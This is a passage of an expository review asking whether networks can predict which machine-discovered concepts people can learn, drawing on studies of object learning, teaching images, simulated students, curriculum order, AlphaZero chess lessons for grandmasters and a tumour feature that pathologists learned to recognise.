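Most of the networks in these studies learned from material that people had made or selected. Photographers frame what interests them, writers describe what they think is worth mentioning, and people choose the labels and tasks. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours networks suited to tasks that people find useful. When such networks agree with one another and with human brains, they may be reflecting the world as people select and describe it.

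Searching for universal dimensions could therefore be a poor way to find concepts that people lack. It would mostly find familiar concepts, and it would exclude any unfamiliar concept that only a few networks had learned. The 78% of model-specific dimensions that people couldn't interpret may include such concepts, but they may also be accidents of training or of the extraction method.

The 4% of highly universal dimensions that people couldn't interpret are more promising, because many networks have them and no obvious human category explains them. Some were probably misrated, since individual raters typically agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time. Researchers could check the rest by showing people more examples of each dimension and testing whether they learn to pick out new examples.

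## Neural networks as stand-ins for human learners

Because testing every unfamiliar concept on people is slow, researchers could first narrow the list with a surrogate learner, a network whose learning they use to predict what people will find easy or hard to learn. A surrogate might predict three things:

- which concepts people find hardest
- how many examples people need
- which teaching examples help people most

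A network can match people in one of these respects but not in another. Suppose people need 5, 10 and 40 examples to learn three concepts, and a network needs 50, 100 and 400. The network matches the order of difficulty but needs ten times as many examples. It might also learn best from examples that don't help people at all.

### Learning to recognize new objects

Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, compared people with 2,408 models on 64 learning tasks. Each task used two computer-generated objects that the participants had never seen, and consisted of 100 different pictures. Each picture showed one of the objects for 0.2 seconds, at a random position, size and angle against a random background. The participant pressed a key to say which object it was, then learned whether the answer was right. Seventy people took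 part, and each task had results from 50 of them. They could only guess on the first picture, but they averaged 65% correct on the second and 87% on the last. Some pairs of objects were reliably harder than others.

Each model had two parts. The first was a layer from a network trained on ordinary photographs, which turned each picture into an activation x and never changed. The second was a simple learner that kept a list of weights w for each key and pressed the key with the higher score, w·x. After the feedback, it updated the weights:

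w ← w + βx,

where β depends on the feedback and on the learning rule. Lee and DiCarlo combined layers from 19 network designs with seven such rules.

Suppose all the weights start at zero and the first picture, of object 1, has activation (2, 1). The learner guesses F and is right. If β is 0.1, the weights for F become (0.2, 0.1). Another picture of object 1, with activation (1.8, 1.2), now scores 0.48 for F and 0 for J, so the learner presses F. A picture of object 2, with activation (−1, 1), scores −0.1 for F and 0 for J, so the learner correctly presses J. One example is enough because the layer places the two objects in very different directions. If their activations were thoroughly mixed, this learner could never separate them well.

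The best 1% of the models came close to the human learning curves. Their predictions were typically off by about 8 percentage points, and even a perfect model would have been off by about 5 because the human data were limited. They also tended to do worse on the pairs of objects that people found hard. The choice of layer explained 99.8% of the variation in how well the models matched people, and the choice of learning rule explained less than 0.1%. So for these tasks, how a model represented the pictures mattered far more than how it learned from feedback. Layers near the end of a network worked best.

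All the models were worse than people over the first five pictures, although many caught up later. In a second experiment, participants practised with a single picture of each object and then had to recognize altered versions. The best models did worse than people when the object changed size or the picture was blurred, speckled with noise or missing some pixels.

Both comparisons used averages over many people. Five of the 22 participants who completed all 64 tasks were clearly more accurate than the best model, averaging 92% against its 88%. A surrogate that matches the average learner may therefore underestimate the best learners, which matters if the intended students are experts.

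### Choosing and improving teaching images

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used adversarially trained networks, the kind whose metamers people recognize more easily, to choose better teaching examples. They first tested whether such a network could predict which photographs people would misidentify. Participants saw a photograph of an animal for 17 milliseconds and chose its type from 16 options. When a random correct answer was paired with a random wrong one, the network's score for the true animal type was higher on the correctly identified photograph 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

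The same score can be used to make a picture easier. Talbot and colleagues looked for a small change δ to a picture x that maximizes

L<sub>correct</sub>(x + δ) − average of L<sub>other</sub>(x + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε,

where L is the network's score for a class and ε limits the size of the change. This is the reverse of making an adversarial example. With the animal photographs, they maximized only the score for the correct type, and people's accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 84%. Ordinary tools for adjusting contrast and lighting made no significant difference.

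They then taught people three unfamiliar tasks: identifying four species of moth, identifying four kinds of skin lesion, and telling harmless colon tissue from pre-cancerous tissue. Across all the experiments, 521 people took part, with about 30 in most groups. Each learner saw 128 training images with feedback, then 40 random, unaltered test images without it. The control group also trained on random, unaltered images. The L-WISE group started with enhanced versions of the easiest images, moved on to harder and less enhanced ones, and finished with ordinary images.

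The L-WISE groups did better on all three tasks, with reported gains of 33% to 72% in the margin above guessing. On the moths, for example, accuracy rose from 47% to 60%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin rose from 22 points to 35, or by 58% when calculated from unrounded figures. The L-WISE groups finished the same number of training images in 20% to 23% less time.

Further groups received only part of the treatment. The table gives their accuracy on the final test.

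| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 38% |
| Easier images, in order of difficulty | 49% | 44% |
| Easier images, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced images, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced images, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easier and enhanced, in order (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

Choosing easier images helped at least as much when they were shuffled as when their difficulty increased gradually, so the benefit came from the images themselves. Enhancement worked better when it faded over time. The full method wasn't significantly more accurate than fading enhancement alone or shuffled easy images alone.

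These results are good evidence that a network can help pick examples for people. However, the network had already learned the moths and lesions from labeled images, so the experiment tested how well it assessed the examples, not whether it learned as people do. The method can also make a category look too uniform. Strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles tended to become smooth blobs, though real moles vary much more.

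### Similar representations matter as well as skill

A teacher can know all the answers and still choose poor examples. Suppose a student thinks of six items as lying in a row, p q r s t u, where the first three belong to class A and the last three to class B. The student sees one labeled example of each class and gives every other item the label of the nearer example. The best examples, q and t, lead the student to label everything correctly. But if the teacher thinks of the items in the order q p r t s u, p and s look like the most typical examples. Given those, the student wrongly puts r in class B, because r is closer to s than to p in the student's order.

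*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a task called GRADE and 480 people. Participants saw a grid of blank cells or of stick-figure dinosaurs, with one labeled example of each class, and had to label the rest. A simulated teacher had chosen the examples using its own arrangement of the same grid. The researchers swapped items in the teacher's arrangement to control how similar it was to the participant's. They combined six levels of similarity, two class layouts (the grid's four quarters or its columns) and the two kinds of grid to make 24 conditions of 20 people each.

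People generally learned more from teachers whose arrangement was closer to their own. They reached about the same accuracy with an error-free teacher at a similarity of 0.3 as with a teacher that had a 40% error rate and a similarity of 0.8.

That comparison is partly simulated, because the participants only had teachers who made no errors. Sucholutsky and colleagues added the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct labels at random and scoring people's existing answers against the changed labels. If someone had labeled 90% of the items correctly among four classes, changing 40% of the labels would lower the score to about 55%. A real student might react differently to a wrong label, since the participants expected one example of each class and might have noticed if two examples had the same label.

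The effect of similarity doesn't depend on these simulated errors, though it was less clear when the classes were columns. With blank cells in columns, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.59, which wasn't significant with only six teachers. Many participants in this condition seemed to expect some other pattern, such as tiles, and didn't just copy the label of the nearest example.

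A network that teaches an unnamed concept usually performs very well already. More skill would add little to a chess lesson from AlphaZero, for example, but a change in which positions the network treats as typical could make the lesson much easier or harder to follow. Skill is also a poor reason to choose a network as a surrogate for human learners. Researchers need to measure whether the network groups examples as people do, for instance by asking people which of three examples is the odd one out and comparing their choices with the network's.

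People also differ from one another. In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues had a teacher choose examples to suit a whole class. Students did well in a class of one, but average accuracy fell quickly as the teacher had to accommodate more students with different arrangements. A single surrogate for all human learners could have the same problem.

### Artificial languages and first words

People and networks can find the same languages easy even when one memorizes better than the other. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) used ten small artificial languages that describe shapes moving in different directions. In the more structured languages, related scenes have related names. For example, "fest-ii" and "fest-ui", which differ in one letter, describe the same shape moving in two directions. In a less structured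 language, the corresponding names might be "kuim" and "goom".

Galke and colleagues compared people's answers from an earlier experiment with those of the language model GPT-3.5 and 1,000 small networks that started with random weights. When the language they had learned was more structured, all three named new scenes more systematically and their answers were more alike. For one new scene, a person and GPT-3.5 both wrote "muif-i", and a small network wrote "muif-a". Unlike GPT-3.5, the small networks hadn't already learned from human text, so the advantage of structure doesn't depend on knowing a human language.

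People remembered less than the networks did. They got 33% of the names they had studied wrong, compared with 7% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for the small networks after 100 rounds of training. GPT-3.5 also had the studied names in its prompt while it answered. The networks were therefore a better guide to which languages are easier than to how much people would remember. Groups of people had invented the languages while communicating with each other.

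The resemblance is much weaker for the words children learn first. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In this model, the log-odds that a child says a word at age t are

ξ + κ log(t/a<sub>0</sub>) + log H − δ,

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, δ is the word's difficulty, a<sub>0</sub> is a reference age and H is a constant for waking hours. If κ is 1, each hour of hearing language counts equally. If κ is larger, later hours count for more.

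The estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 50% chance of saying a given word at 20 months. With κ = 1, the chance at 22 months would be 52%, but with κ = 10.6 it would be 73%. Frank also trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The κ estimates for these networks stayed close to 1, whether the networks were trained repeatedly on the same text or from scratch on increasingly large samples.

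Children may speed up because their memory and attention mature, or because the words they already know help them learn new ones. The estimates rely on parents' reports of what children say, which can change for reasons other than vocabulary. Even so, the gap is so large that a language model's training time can't be converted into a child's age at any fixed rate. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) also reports much steeper learning in children than in models, and only a modest relation between which words are hard for children and which are hard for models.

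Language models also seem to be poor predictors of the order in which children learn words. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) tried several measures of when a model has learned a word, and none correlated strongly with the age at which children learn it. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that a model's learning order added nothing to a prediction based on how common a word is, how concrete it is and its part of speech. In a separate analysis, models trained on a particular child's surroundings were slightly better than chance at predicting which words that child could say, but word frequency alone did slightly better still. A surrogate should therefore have to beat simple predictors like these before researchers rely on it.

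### Language models as simulated students

Exam boards normally try out new questions on students to find out how hard the questions are. Language models might replace these trials, either by estimating how students would do or by taking the test themselves. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four sets of questions with results from real students.

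| Questions | Correlation of models' estimates with real difficulty | Correlation of models' own errors with real difficulty | Hardest third for students that at least 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% |
| English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% |

The models' average estimates predicted difficulty only weakly, and the models agreed more with one another than with the students. The models' own errors predicted difficulty no better, partly because there were so few. If nearly every model answers a question correctly, their answers can't show whether students would find it moderately or extremely hard.

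Li and colleagues also asked the models to answer as weak students, but this usually changed their accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. More capable models were not always better at estimating difficulty, as GPT-5 had an average correlation of 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 had 0.44. When GPT-5 made several estimates while playing different kinds of student, the average of those estimates had a correlation of 0.47, though this probably reflects random errors averaging out more than success at imitating students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes similar problems in earlier work, where strong models scored like the top 5% of American schoolchildren and one stayed at 99% whichever student it was asked to imitate.

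Simulated students did much better in Acquaye, Huang and colleagues' *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), which used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a US national assessment. Each model role-played a class of students at four levels of ability, and the researchers counted how many answered correctly. These counts correlated with real students' results at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Asking the models directly what share of students would succeed worked poorly.

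Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are weaker at mathematics make better simulated students, but ability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. One version of Gemma solved 83% of the questions itself and reached a correlation of 0.72 for grade 8, while a version of Llama solved 81% and reached only 0.44. Evidently, two models of nearly equal skill can make very different kinds of mistakes when simulating students.

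Medical questions remain harder to predict. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had models compare questions in pairs and say which was harder. They turned the comparisons into a difficulty score s for each question, using

P(i harder than j) = exp(s<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(s<sub>i</sub>) + exp(s<sub>j</sub>)).

If two questions have scores of 1 and 0, for example, a model should pick the first as harder 73% of the time. Combined with other information, these scores predicted real difficulty on two licensing exams with correlations of 0.447 and 0.494, about as well as direct ratings from Claude Opus 5, a stronger model. Adding information about how thirteen models answered the questions improved the predictions only slightly, and the gains could have been due to chance. On these exams, models were more useful for judging how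 hard questions are for people than as substitutes for human examinees.

In all these studies, the students had finished learning before they took the test. A question may be hard because few students have come across a simple fact that they could learn in a minute, or because it depends on an idea that takes months to grasp. Even a good prediction of exam difficulty wouldn't show which reason applies, so it can't replace a test of how people respond to a lesson.

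### The order of a lesson

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, gave people and networks the same lessons. In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in their wings, body pattern and antennae, which gave eight combinations. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the combinations, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw the same number of exceptions over 240 trials, but some people saw them mostly late, some mostly early and some throughout. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same sequence of bugs that person had seen.

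The table gives the share of learners whose answers on the final test fitted the rule and both exceptions.

| When the exceptions appeared | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 65% | 51% |
| Throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Mostly early | 19% | 29% |

The networks correctly predicted the best and worst orders, but not the size of the effect. Seeing exceptions late rather than throughout raised the share by 21 points in people and 10 in networks. It also made people more accurate on the bugs that followed the rule, but made networks 2.4 points less accurate. This loss disappeared when the networks received a final block with the usual mix of bugs, so it probably came from having just seen so many exceptions.

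Rubruck and colleagues had adjusted the networks' learning rate and noise to fit people's average accuracy, so some of the resemblance came from the fitting. A second experiment, with 1,027 new people, was a stronger test. Rubruck and colleagues kept the same settings and predicted that showing exceptions late would help more if learners had first practised a task that depends on only one feature. After such practice, the networks represented the bugs almost entirely along one dimension and had to recover the features they had learned to ignore. Other learners first practised a task that requires combining two features.

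The prediction held for both networks and people. In networks, introducing the exceptions late raised accuracy on them by 5.1 points after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after two-feature practice. In people, it raised the share following the full pattern by the end of training from 42% to 79% after one-feature practice and from 51% to 73% after two-feature practice. When the researchers stopped the networks' internal representations from changing, the type of practice no longer mattered. A surrogate with fixed features, like those of Lee and DiCarlo, would therefore not have shown this effect.

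### Why unfamiliar machine concepts are a harder case

The clearest successes all involved material that people could already perceive. Lee and DiCarlo's objects were new, but the differences in their shapes were visible. The moth species were unfamiliar to the learners, but other people had defined them and labeled the photographs. The bugs had only three features, all visible. The learners mainly had to discover which visible differences mattered. The image networks' features were also already fairly close to human ones, because of either the layers the researchers selected or adversarial training.

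An unnamed concept may depend on differences that people don't notice. Researchers often find a concept's vector because that vector separates examples well in a network's activations. A simple learner that uses the same activations only has to find the vector again, so it should learn the concept quickly even if people can't. The student that learned AlphaZero's chess concepts had a similar advantage, because it was an earlier version of the same network.

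A surrogate with more human-like features would make the test fairer, but researchers can check the resemblance only on material they have shown to people. A network might group photographs of animals much as people do and still group chess positions quite differently. Networks can also differ from people on abstract visual concepts. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) compared an image network's progress in training with people's performance at different ages. The two correlated at 0.50, but this is weak evidence of resemblance because both generally improve with experience. People improved on all seven kinds of concept, while the network hardly learned three of them, including symmetry and mirror-image figures.

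Training networks to learn new tasks from a few examples may produce better stand-ins for human learners. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, trained a network on thousands of tasks that linked images to high-level concepts, without using any human data. Its representations predicted people's similarity judgments, and how people learned rules about meaning, better than those of the original image networks. People already have these concepts, so the result doesn't show how well such a network would predict how people learn a concept they lack.

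A surrogate might also fail to learn an unfamiliar concept from a short lesson that would work for people. Every model that Lee and DiCarlo tested learned more slowly than people at the start, and children need fewer and fewer examples to learn a new word as they grow. People can also ask questions and reason about why an example belongs to a concept, which most of these surrogates couldn't do.

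## Whether people can learn what a student network has learned

The most direct evidence on whether people can learn a network's unnamed concepts comes from four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts. Schut and colleagues had already taught each concept to a student network, but their study provides little evidence on whether a network's success predicts a person's, mainly because of how the researchers chose the concepts.

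### The grandmaster study

The four players ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all had won world championship titles. Each went through three phases:

1. They solved puzzles that were prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept.
2. They looked at the same puzzles again, now with the moves that AlphaZero would play and the replies it expected.
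3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. Each player was given different concepts, so the study covered 13 concepts but tested each with only one player.

| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
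|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) or 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) or 24 of 52 (46%) |

The last player's final score is uncertain. The 2025 article lists it as 7 of 15 but reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. The 2023 preprint gives 44%, which also fits 7 of 16.

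The total rose by about 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points if every puzzle is treated as an independent trial. The first player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers, and the fourth for 1. All four players improved, which would happen 1 time in 16 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall.

The article also reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If scores changed by whole numbers, the smallest standard error consistent with those counts and that average is about 0.32. With that standard error, the average gain would still be 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is statistically significant if the results for different concepts are independent. But one player's results on several concepts probably aren't independent,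 since tiredness or warming up would affect all of them.

### A learned concept and an unlearned one

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using short-term threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, often by moving one's pieces to better squares.

In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which tempts the opponent to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the opponent's pawn has now moved and left a weakness near the king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, which players usually value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, which they value at 6 together. AlphaZero comes out ahead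 because the pawn has moved, and would lose if the pawn were still on its old square.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice beside AlphaZero's own king, where players normally want protection. The grandmaster missed this plan too, and later called the pawn move "not natural". Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two puzzles may not be obvious.

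The 2023 preprint also describes a concept favouring space over material that a grandmaster did not learn. Material is the total value of a player's pieces, and space is roughly how much of the board those pieces can use. Most players learn early to count material and are reluctant to give any up. That reluctance may have made the concept hard to accept, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the concept that was learned also involved giving up a queen.

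Four puzzles are too few to say confidently that a player has learned a particular concept. Suppose a player always has a 25% chance of solving a puzzle and learns nothing. The chance of solving none of the first four is 32%, and the chance of solving at least two of the next four is 26%. Both would happen for about 8% of concepts.

### The missing comparisons

Neither the preprint nor the 2025 article reports a control group. Schut and colleagues trained the student network separately on random positions for comparison, but they gave no grandmaster an equivalent lesson. The players might have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because the final puzzles happened to be easier. They might also have learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero without understanding any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility, and reply that top players routinely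 look for such moves anyway.

To separate these explanations, researchers could have some players study AlphaZero's answers to puzzles on different concepts, then give everyone the same final test. They could also swap the first and last sets of puzzles for half of the players, so that a difference in difficulty would cancel out.

Schut and colleagues showed people only concepts that the student network had learned, so their study cannot show whether the student's success predicts people's success. The grandmasters improved on 8 of these 13 concepts. If they would have improved just as often on concepts the student failed to learn, the student's results would be useless for predicting theirs. A much lower rate, such as 1 of 13, would make the student a good guide. A control group would show whether the lessons worked, but not whether the student predicted which ones would work.

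Filtering the concepts made sensible use of the grandmasters' limited time. But to test whether the filter predicts human learning, researchers would need to include some concepts that failed it. Those concepts would need enough clear prototypes for a fair lesson, since nobody could learn much from a vector that applies to a single position. Researchers could also check whether people improve most on the concepts that the student network learned best. That would require several people for each concept, so that one player's strengths didn't decide the result.

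Schut and colleagues call their human study a proof of concept, and they warned in their preprint that teaching a machine may be fundamentally different from teaching a person. They don't claim to have shown that a student network's success in learning a concept predicts whether people can learn it.

### From a student network to a person

Without direct evidence, the case for expecting people to learn what a student network has learned depends on four premises:

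- The student learned the concept and not a shortcut.
- Before the lesson, it lacked the same things that a person lacks.
- It learns in much the same way as a person.
- A person can get enough examples.

A student can do well on unseen prototypes by learning a version of the concept that works only in familiar settings. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* found signs of this in the chess transformer with 270 million weights. Probes for six human concepts, trained on ordinary chess positions, were less accurate on 240 positions from Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting pieces. For "knight outposts", which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. Even for control of the centre, which means the same thing in both games, it fell from 77% to 73%. So the probes detected partly the concept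 and partly the usual arrangements of pieces. A student network related to its teacher might also benefit from the hidden traces behind subliminal learning, which a person could not use.

Researchers can test for particular shortcuts by changing the setting, the student or the source of the answers. The AlphaZero student improved more on related concepts than on unrelated ones, which a general habit wouldn't easily explain. People can take shortcuts too. A grandmaster might learn only to expect odd-looking moves, much as a student network might learn to favour quiet queen moves.

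The student is an earlier copy of AlphaZero, so it may lack ordinary concepts that every grandmaster knows. If the lesson mostly teaches those concepts, the student will improve a great deal while a grandmaster gains nothing.

The student network may also start with an advantage over people. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) describes networks that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists can't do better than chance. One earlier network scored 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A student that already responds to these differences might learn a related concept from a few examples, while a doctor studying the same photographs would lack that starting point.

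In chess, both problems seem manageable. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the first puzzles, so they lacked something the lesson might teach, and they could see every piece on the board. The retinal evidence shows only what ophthalmologists recognize now, and some might learn to see the difference with practice and feedback.

People learn new concepts by building on what they already know, and a network's representations may be unlike a person's. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tested probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of an 18-layer transformer. In the early layers, the probes detected well-defined human concepts with about 80% to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had usually dropped to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. The paper concludes that the network's representations move away from human concepts toward "alien"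 ones. If so, a concept from a late layer may depend on other concepts that people don't have, and examples alone may not be enough to teach those.

A failed probe doesn't show that anything has replaced the human concept. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activation at the point where the network evaluates the chosen move, so a concept could still be present elsewhere in the layer. The third kind read the whole layer but did worse overall, with only 62% accuracy on knight outposts in ordinary chess. It was trained on at most 1,500 positions, each represented by more than 80,000 numbers, so it may have had too little data.

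AlphaZero doesn't show the same drift. Schut and colleagues found in 2023 that vectors for human strategic concepts still scored 0.92 out of 1 at layer 19, one of the two late layers from which they took the new concepts. The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable because the networks and tests were different, but they suggest that human concepts don't always fade in the later layers of a chess network.

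People and AlphaZero seem to use chess concepts differently. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have firm expectations about which ideas matter in a given position, whereas AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between sides of the board. People also play against opponents who get tired and make mistakes, while AlphaZero learned to look for the best move. A grandmaster may therefore have to overcome habits that the student network never had. The GRADE experiments showed that people also learn less from a teacher that groups examples differently than they do.

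Even so, the grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, and described some as "clever". Tempting a pawn forward and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in a surprising way. People may be able to learn such a combination even if they learn quite differently from the student network. But the more a new concept consists of familiar parts, the less we can infer from people learning it about whether they could learn one that doesn't.

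In the lesson, each grandmaster saw only four examples of each concept, mixed with examples of other concepts, and had limited time to study them. The student network went through its prototypes 50 times, so it might have learned a concept that a person could not learn with so little practice.

However, people can learn more than networks do from the first few examples, as they did in Lee and DiCarlo's experiments. Researchers can also choose clearer examples, as in L-WISE. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why a natural-looking move fails. This might help more than many additional puzzles, because a list of correct moves doesn't show what is wrong with the alternatives.

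### Explanatory optimism

None of these premises would be necessary if people could understand any machine concept given the right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this idea explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The idea rules out, or nearly rules out, what they call alien concepts, which matter to a machine's behaviour but could never be understood by people.

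The idea draws on the physicist David Deutsch's analogy between minds and computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds are similar, and any mind above some threshold can understand whatever another such mind can. People have limited memory and attention, but they could make up for this with notes, tools, good explanations and enough time.

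Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They also don't specify which systems belong to the class, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

The analogy also doesn't show how long understanding would take. A person could work through the chess transformer's calculation by hand, but using each of its 270 million weights only once, at one multiplication per second, would take more than eight years without a break. The person would then know the network's move but probably not the reason for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves argue that an explanation has to compress what it explains into a form that helps someone understand it. Some concepts may have no version short enough for a person to keep in mind.

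They also argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has and what the person wants to do. An explanation that suits a grandmaster may not suit a beginner, and even if every concept has an explanation that works for people, a set of chess puzzles may not provide it. If explanatory optimism were true, there would be few or no concepts that people can't learn for the student test to identify, but it might still identify the concepts that are easiest to teach.

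### A strategy passed down through generations

A larger experiment shows that people can learn a machine's discovery and pass it on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game of ten moves through a network of linked points. Each link added to or subtracted from their score. A cautious player could score up to 2,000 by taking ten links worth 200 each. But a player who first accepted three losses of 50 could then take seven links worth 400 each, for up to 2,650.

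The team created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines, which had discovered the better strategy after about five minutes of training. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without being told which were machines. They watched that player's moves, copied them and tried the same network on their own. Each network had a different layout, so memorizing a route wouldn't help.

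In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and 9 of those populations still had it in the final generation. Players in that generation scored 229 points more on average than those in the populations without machines, although four generations separated them from the machines. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation described the strategy in their own words.

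Unlike the grandmaster study, this experiment had a control group and enough people to make luck an unlikely explanation. But the researchers designed the game so that the strategy would be hard to discover and easy to pass on. In earlier trials, people found simpler strategies without help, and couldn't learn or pass on ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. The 9 successes in 15 are therefore not an estimate of the share of machine discoveries that people could learn.

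Players could also use the scores to decide whom to copy, and 90% of the first generation of learners chose a machine. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated players who copied someone at random, the machines no longer had this lasting effect. The benefit of an unnamed concept may be much harder to see. A quiet chess move might help only many moves later, and only if the player understands how to follow it up.

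People were also already familiar with the concept behind the strategy, that it can be worth accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, but they rarely discovered that this game rewarded it. The experiment is good evidence that people can adopt ideas they would seldom have found alone, but weaker evidence that they can learn a concept they have never had.

### A tissue feature that pathologists learned

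A case from medicine comes closer to teaching people a concept found inside a network. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021) describes a network that used images of tumours to predict how long patients would survive. To see what the predictions depended on, the researchers grouped parts of the images into clusters. The cluster with the highest risk score had a distinctive pattern of tumour cells close to fat, and became known as the tumor adipose feature.

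*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that, in a later study, pathologists learned to recognize and score the feature the network had picked out, and that it still helped predict how patients would do. Learning to recognize such a feature in new images is closer to the test that Kim and colleagues propose for machine concepts than choosing a chess move is.

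But people could evidently have found this feature without the network. Other researchers had independently described a sign called SARIFA, in which tumour cells directly touch fat cells with no other tissue between them. For colorectal cancer, a pathologist looks for at least five such cells. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* calls the two features very similar but not identical. The match suggests that the network had found something real about the disease. But because people could find this feature themselves, the pathologists' success doesn't show that they could learn one that people couldn't find on their own.

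Other clusters may be harder to teach. According to *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, a cluster may contain several different visual patterns, so that no precise definition fits every image in it. A pathologist might then learn only the most obvious pattern and agree with the network on only some of the images.

Asking experts to name a cluster wouldn't reveal this problem. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, two teams of eye specialists each looked at ten images from a cluster and suggested up to three features that most of the images shared. This works well when a cluster matches something the specialists already know. If the concept is unfamiliar, they may choose the nearest clinical term and overlook what makes the cluster different. Researchers could check for this by asking the specialists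 to pick new members of the cluster from a mixed set of images, including some that fit the clinical term but that the network puts in other clusters.
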